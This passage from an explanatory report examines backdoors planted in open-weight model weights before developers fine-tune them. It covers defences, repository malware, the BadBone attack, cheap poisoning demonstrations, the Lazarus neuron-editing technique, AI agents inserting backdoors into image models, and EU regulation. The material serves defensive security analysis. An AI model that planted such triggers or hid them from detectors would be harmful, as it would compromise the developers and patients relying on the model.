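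Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that changes how the developer uses the model without altering the model itself. The developer makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and averages the results. A backdoor that depends on a tiny change to the input then stops working, because the noise masks the change. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, though, and too much of it makes the classifier inaccurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. The method suits numerical inputs such as a loan amount or the pixels of a scan. It is less clear how to apply it to a patient's message, where a small change can turn one drug's name into another's.

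Distillation, in which the developer trains the suspect model to imitate a trusted one, has a poor record as a defence. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained their attacked advertising model to match a clean model's probabilities, the training itself activated the attack. The company's name appeared in 6.7 to 17 per cent of answers, depending on the prompts, although the clean model almost never mentioned it. In the image experiments by Jin and colleagues, distillation suppressed the backdoor, but later fine-tuning partly restored it.

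Distilling in the other direction, from the suspect model into the trusted one, makes more sense. The trusted model would learn only what the suspect does on the prompts the developer chooses, so it would probably not pick up a behaviour tied to a trigger those prompts never contain. The detection method of Haselhorst and colleagues relies on the planted behaviour not transferring. But they used the resulting model only for comparison and did not show that it could replace the suspect. Prompts that did bring out the planted behaviour would teach it to the trusted model. If the two models share an ancestor, subliminal learning could carry over other traits too.

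Developers can also merge the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that merged in clean weights to improve backdoor removal. However, a supplier can prepare for merging, and in Zhan, Egashira and colleagues' experiments, even a merge with a safe model triggered the planted behaviour. Merging also normally requires two versions of the same original model. If the suspect model is a stranger's altered copy of one the hospital trusts, the hospital can get the original and fine-tune that instead.

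## Has it happened, and what is asked of those who build on other people's models?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a developer fine-tuning and deploying a model whose supplier had hidden an attack in its weights. Criminals attack people through public model repositories, but in the confirmed cases the harmful part was a program or template that came with the weights. Researchers have built attacks into weights in laboratories, and many developers would be exposed if a supplier used one.

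### What attackers have put on public repositories

In May 2026, one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face was a fake. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it imitated the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded and ran a data-stealing program on Windows computers. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it.

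The number of victims is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but also cites HiddenLayer's view that these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". A hospital that chose a model for its popularity would have relied on numbers the attacker could fake. A safe weight format wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious code was in a separate script.

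Known malware is rare in model repositories. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. That count covers only malicious code, so it doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights.

In November 2026, Düzgün found five models with malicious chat templates. These are closer to what the hospital has to fear, because a template can change how a model answers. They show that attackers outside the laboratory have begun to tamper with models' instructions, though these attacks did not involve fine-tuning.

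### BadBone

In June 2026, the trade publication Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* described BadBone, an attack on image models that stays dormant until a developer adapts the model. It relies on prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute and typically trains a small addition to the input while leaving the weights unchanged. The backdoor works only if the developer has adapted the model this way and the picture contains the attacker's trigger.

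In one test, the trigger succeeded 0.10 per cent of the time before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99 per cent of the time on standard image tests. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. A third detector flagged the larger models of one design but missed most of the others.

The attack requires the supplier to know roughly what the developer will use the model for. When the researchers prepared a model with unsuitable data, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless for its intended task, which a developer would notice. The attack also requires the developer to follow the supplier's advice on how the model's original categories correspond to the new ones.

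Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in deployed systems. That statement covers only BadBone, which does not depend on fine-tuning the weights. A month later, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) stated more broadly that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. The research on weight-level attacks that followed in November describes experiments and reports no victims.

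### Demonstrations have become cheap

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour, for less than 100 dollars. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, a software security company. According to Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

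The model regularly produced the flaw, even when requests covered unfamiliar subjects. This suggests a general tendency to produce flawed code more than a backdoor with a narrow trigger, so a developer who inspected the code it generated might well find the flaw. Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones, but this was a single informal experiment, and the persistence studies found no consistent effect of size.

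Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, says the experiment shows that attackers can compromise open-weight models without detection. The experiment is good evidence about how much effort an attack takes, but weaker evidence about whether it would be detected. It also doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the altered model further. Clean fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, so further training might undo much of what an attacker did in an hour.

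Mada used a narrower trigger with similarly few resources. Working alone with one graphics processor, Mada took between 14 minutes and a few hours to alter each of five models. The altered models inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they changed a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This behaviour would badly expose a company that maintains Linux but would never appear in a hospital's use of the models.

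Other attackers may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that a technique called Lazarus could plant a short malicious payload in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The agent then carries out the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The edited neurons were dormant, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

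Dormant neurons are a sensible place to hide a backdoor because they contribute little to ordinary answers. If they also stay inactive on the developer's data, fine-tuning will barely change them, as with the inactive neurons in *Fine-Pruning*. The backdoor may be less protected from fine-tuning in language models, where many neurons never switch off completely and so still receive small gradients.

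Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits, but attackers can use the same kind of agent. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 put backdoors into models that interpret images. The agents inspected the weights, edited them directly and helped design a visual trigger that people would not notice. The attack succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time in content moderation and 78 to 100 per cent in reading text from images, without reducing accuracy on clean images. An attacker may therefore no longer need to know how to plant a backdoor.

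Two days after the Lazarus research, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft published their warning about poisoned datasets and checkpoints in coding agents. Two of them, Bullwinkel and Severi, had also worked on Microsoft's backdoor scanner. Coding agents often have permission to run commands, so an attacker who has poisoned an agent's model may not need any other flaw in its software.

An attacker can also start much earlier, by poisoning the supplier's pretraining data. The attack by Hu and colleagues still sometimes worked when they poisoned only 0.0005 per cent of the data. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is 500,000 tokens, about as much text as a few long novels.

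### Who depends on other people's models

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Users of these models expect the weights to differ from the original's, so a difference would not reveal that the uploader had also added a backdoor.

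Code that comes with models is also widespread. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning* cites a survey of five platforms that found more than 45,000 repositories containing model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates this code from the rest of the computer. When a popular model needs its own code, thousands of models derived from it can need that code too.

The same paper gives reasons to think that training data would contain private information worth stealing. South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers in 2024. Canadian regulators reported in 2026 that conversations used to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained sensitive information despite filtering and human review. Both cases suggest that a hospital should not count on having removed every private detail from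 its messages, though neither involved a hostile supplier.

Large commercial products also depend on other people's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and added continued pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale RL. Cursor controlled much of the training, but not how the starting weights were produced. There is no evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

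Composer 2 also shows why results for small models are hard to apply to industry. Cursor's continued pretraining may have changed the weights much more than the fine-tuning in most persistence experiments, which could weaken a backdoor. But the later training stages resemble those in which Zhan and colleagues saw a surviving backdoor persist through RL. A published test at that scale would be very useful but expensive.

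Developers don't seem to be growing more cautious as they come to rely on such models. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that lower costs, privacy and greater control are attracting organisations to open-weight models, but that many fail to address the risks. This is an opinion piece, but the hospital fits its description well because it chose a local model for privacy.

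### How much does the absence of cases mean?

One reasonable view is that the threat is mostly hypothetical. Millions of people use open-weight models, and security companies have strong commercial reasons to find a backdoored one. An attacker who wants passwords can get them faster with an ordinary malicious script, like the one in the fake OpenAI repository, than by backdooring a model and waiting for somebody to deploy it. A large supplier that planted a backdoor would also risk its whole business.

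flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* adds that developers already have a good defence against tampered copies. A malicious copy has a different hash, so developers who insist on the original supplier's file never load it. The post also argues that open weights make auditing possible, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can replace it without telling anyone. As an example of successful detection, it cites work by Anthropic in which simple probes of a model's internal activity recognised when the company's own backdoored models were about to misbehave. The score was above 99 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

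The opposite view is that nobody has found a case because the detection methods are poor. Semgrep points out that an analyst can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but cannot do this with a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduced the company's scanner, explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Semgrep sells security products and employs Paxton-Fear, so it has an interest in the problem, but the detection studies support its point that backdoors are hard to detect.

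A simple calculation shows why the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same silence. Suppose that attackers have released *n* backdoored models, and that each has a probability *d* of someone discovering and publicly reporting it. If the discoveries are independent, the probability that nobody has reported any is

$$P(\text{no reported cases})=(1-d)^n.$$

| Chance of discovery per model | 1 backdoored model | 10 backdoored models | 50 backdoored models |
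|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Ten backdoored models could easily all go unreported if each had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, but that would be very unlikely if each had a 50 per cent chance.

The true value of *d* surely depends on the behaviour. In one test by Gloaguen and colleagues, a model began to advertise a company in almost half its answers after fine-tuning. If a popular model did this, some users would probably complain, so the lack of such complaints is fairly good evidence that these attacks are not common. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors that target one organisation, or that leak patients' messages only in response to a secret instruction.

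Anthropic's probes succeeded on models that the company had backdoored itself, so their success doesn't close this gap. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models using a direction built from the same six questions as one of those probes, but it worked no better than random directions. Recognising a behaviour and stopping it are different tasks, so this result doesn't show that the probes fail, but it suggests that one simple method may not work on an unfamiliar model.

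Hashes don't protect against the original supplier. On this problem, Semgrep and flyingpenguin both refer to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson described a compiler that secretly put a backdoor into the programs it built, including later versions of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Semgrep concludes that a user has to trust everything that went into building a system. flyingpenguin replies that independent reproduction can solve this, and that the equivalent for a model would be retraining it from verified data.

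Repeating the supplier's training and comparing the resulting weights would be a strong check, but a developer could do this only if the supplier published all the data and the training procedure. It would also cost about as much as the original training. Small differences in rounding between processors would probably make the two sets of weights differ, so someone would still have to decide whether the two models behaved the same.

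In practice, the two sides ask for much the same things. Both want suppliers to document where a model came from and independent organisations to verify it. Semgrep also wants outsiders to be able to check the data, the filtering and each stage of training. But it notes that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem". Suppliers openly train models to refuse some requests, such as help with hacking, so an auditor who finds a planted behaviour still has to judge whether it is legitimate.

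### Official guidance

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers hostile suppliers and warns that a backdoor in a pretrained model can persist through a developer's fine-tuning and further safety training. It mentions malware scans, safe file formats, and designing an application on the assumption that its model is untrustworthy. For the hospital, the last of these would mean letting the model draft replies without network access and having a clinician review them before they reach the patient. The taxonomy is a reference work, so developers have no legal duty to follow it.

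*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, gives more direct instructions. It tells organisations not to run an imported model in their normal computing environment straight away, but to inspect it in a secure, separate environment before tuning or deploying it. This is good advice against malicious code. It is less effective against a model that behaves well until somebody fine-tunes it, unless the organisation also fine-tunes the model there as a trial and tests the result.

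Government work on foreign models has dealt more with their general weaknesses than with backdoors. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A hospital should consider this when choosing a model, but the result concerns attacks by outsiders and is not evidence that DeepSeek planted a backdoor.

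### European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build with them. A hospital that builds a message-drafting system for its own use is normally the provider of that system. It may also become the provider of a model, depending on how much it changed the one it downloaded.

Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use computing power as the measure. The developer becomes a model provider if

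$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac13\,C_{\text{original}},$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer who can't find out the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is among the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The hospital would be far below either limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight and token. If its 500,000 exchanges average 300 tokens, one pass through them with a 31-billion-parameter model takes

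$$6\times(31\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{8})\approx 2.8\times10^{19}$$

operations, about a 1,200th of the lower limit. A company that continues pretraining and then runs large-scale RL could come much closer. If it crossed the limit, its duties as a model provider would cover only its own modification.

Computing power measures how much a developer has added to a model reasonably well, but it measures how dangerous the change is poorly. Paxton-Fear needed only ten examples to plant a backdoor, and Lazarus plants one by changing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. A re-uploader who used either method would need far less computing power than the limit, and so would not count as a model provider on that basis.

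The Act requires model providers to document their models for regulators and for developers who build on them, to adopt a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The hospital may therefore have a weaker legal claim to information about its open-weight model than it would for a closed one. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and protect them against security threats, but none of these duties requires them to prove that the weights contain no backdoor.

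The Act comes closest to addressing hostile suppliers in its rules for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage tools. Article 15 requires such systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. A hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model for triage would therefore be responsible for guarding against what its supplier might have planted. The article does not specify a method, so the hospital would have to choose among defences that each work against only some attacks.
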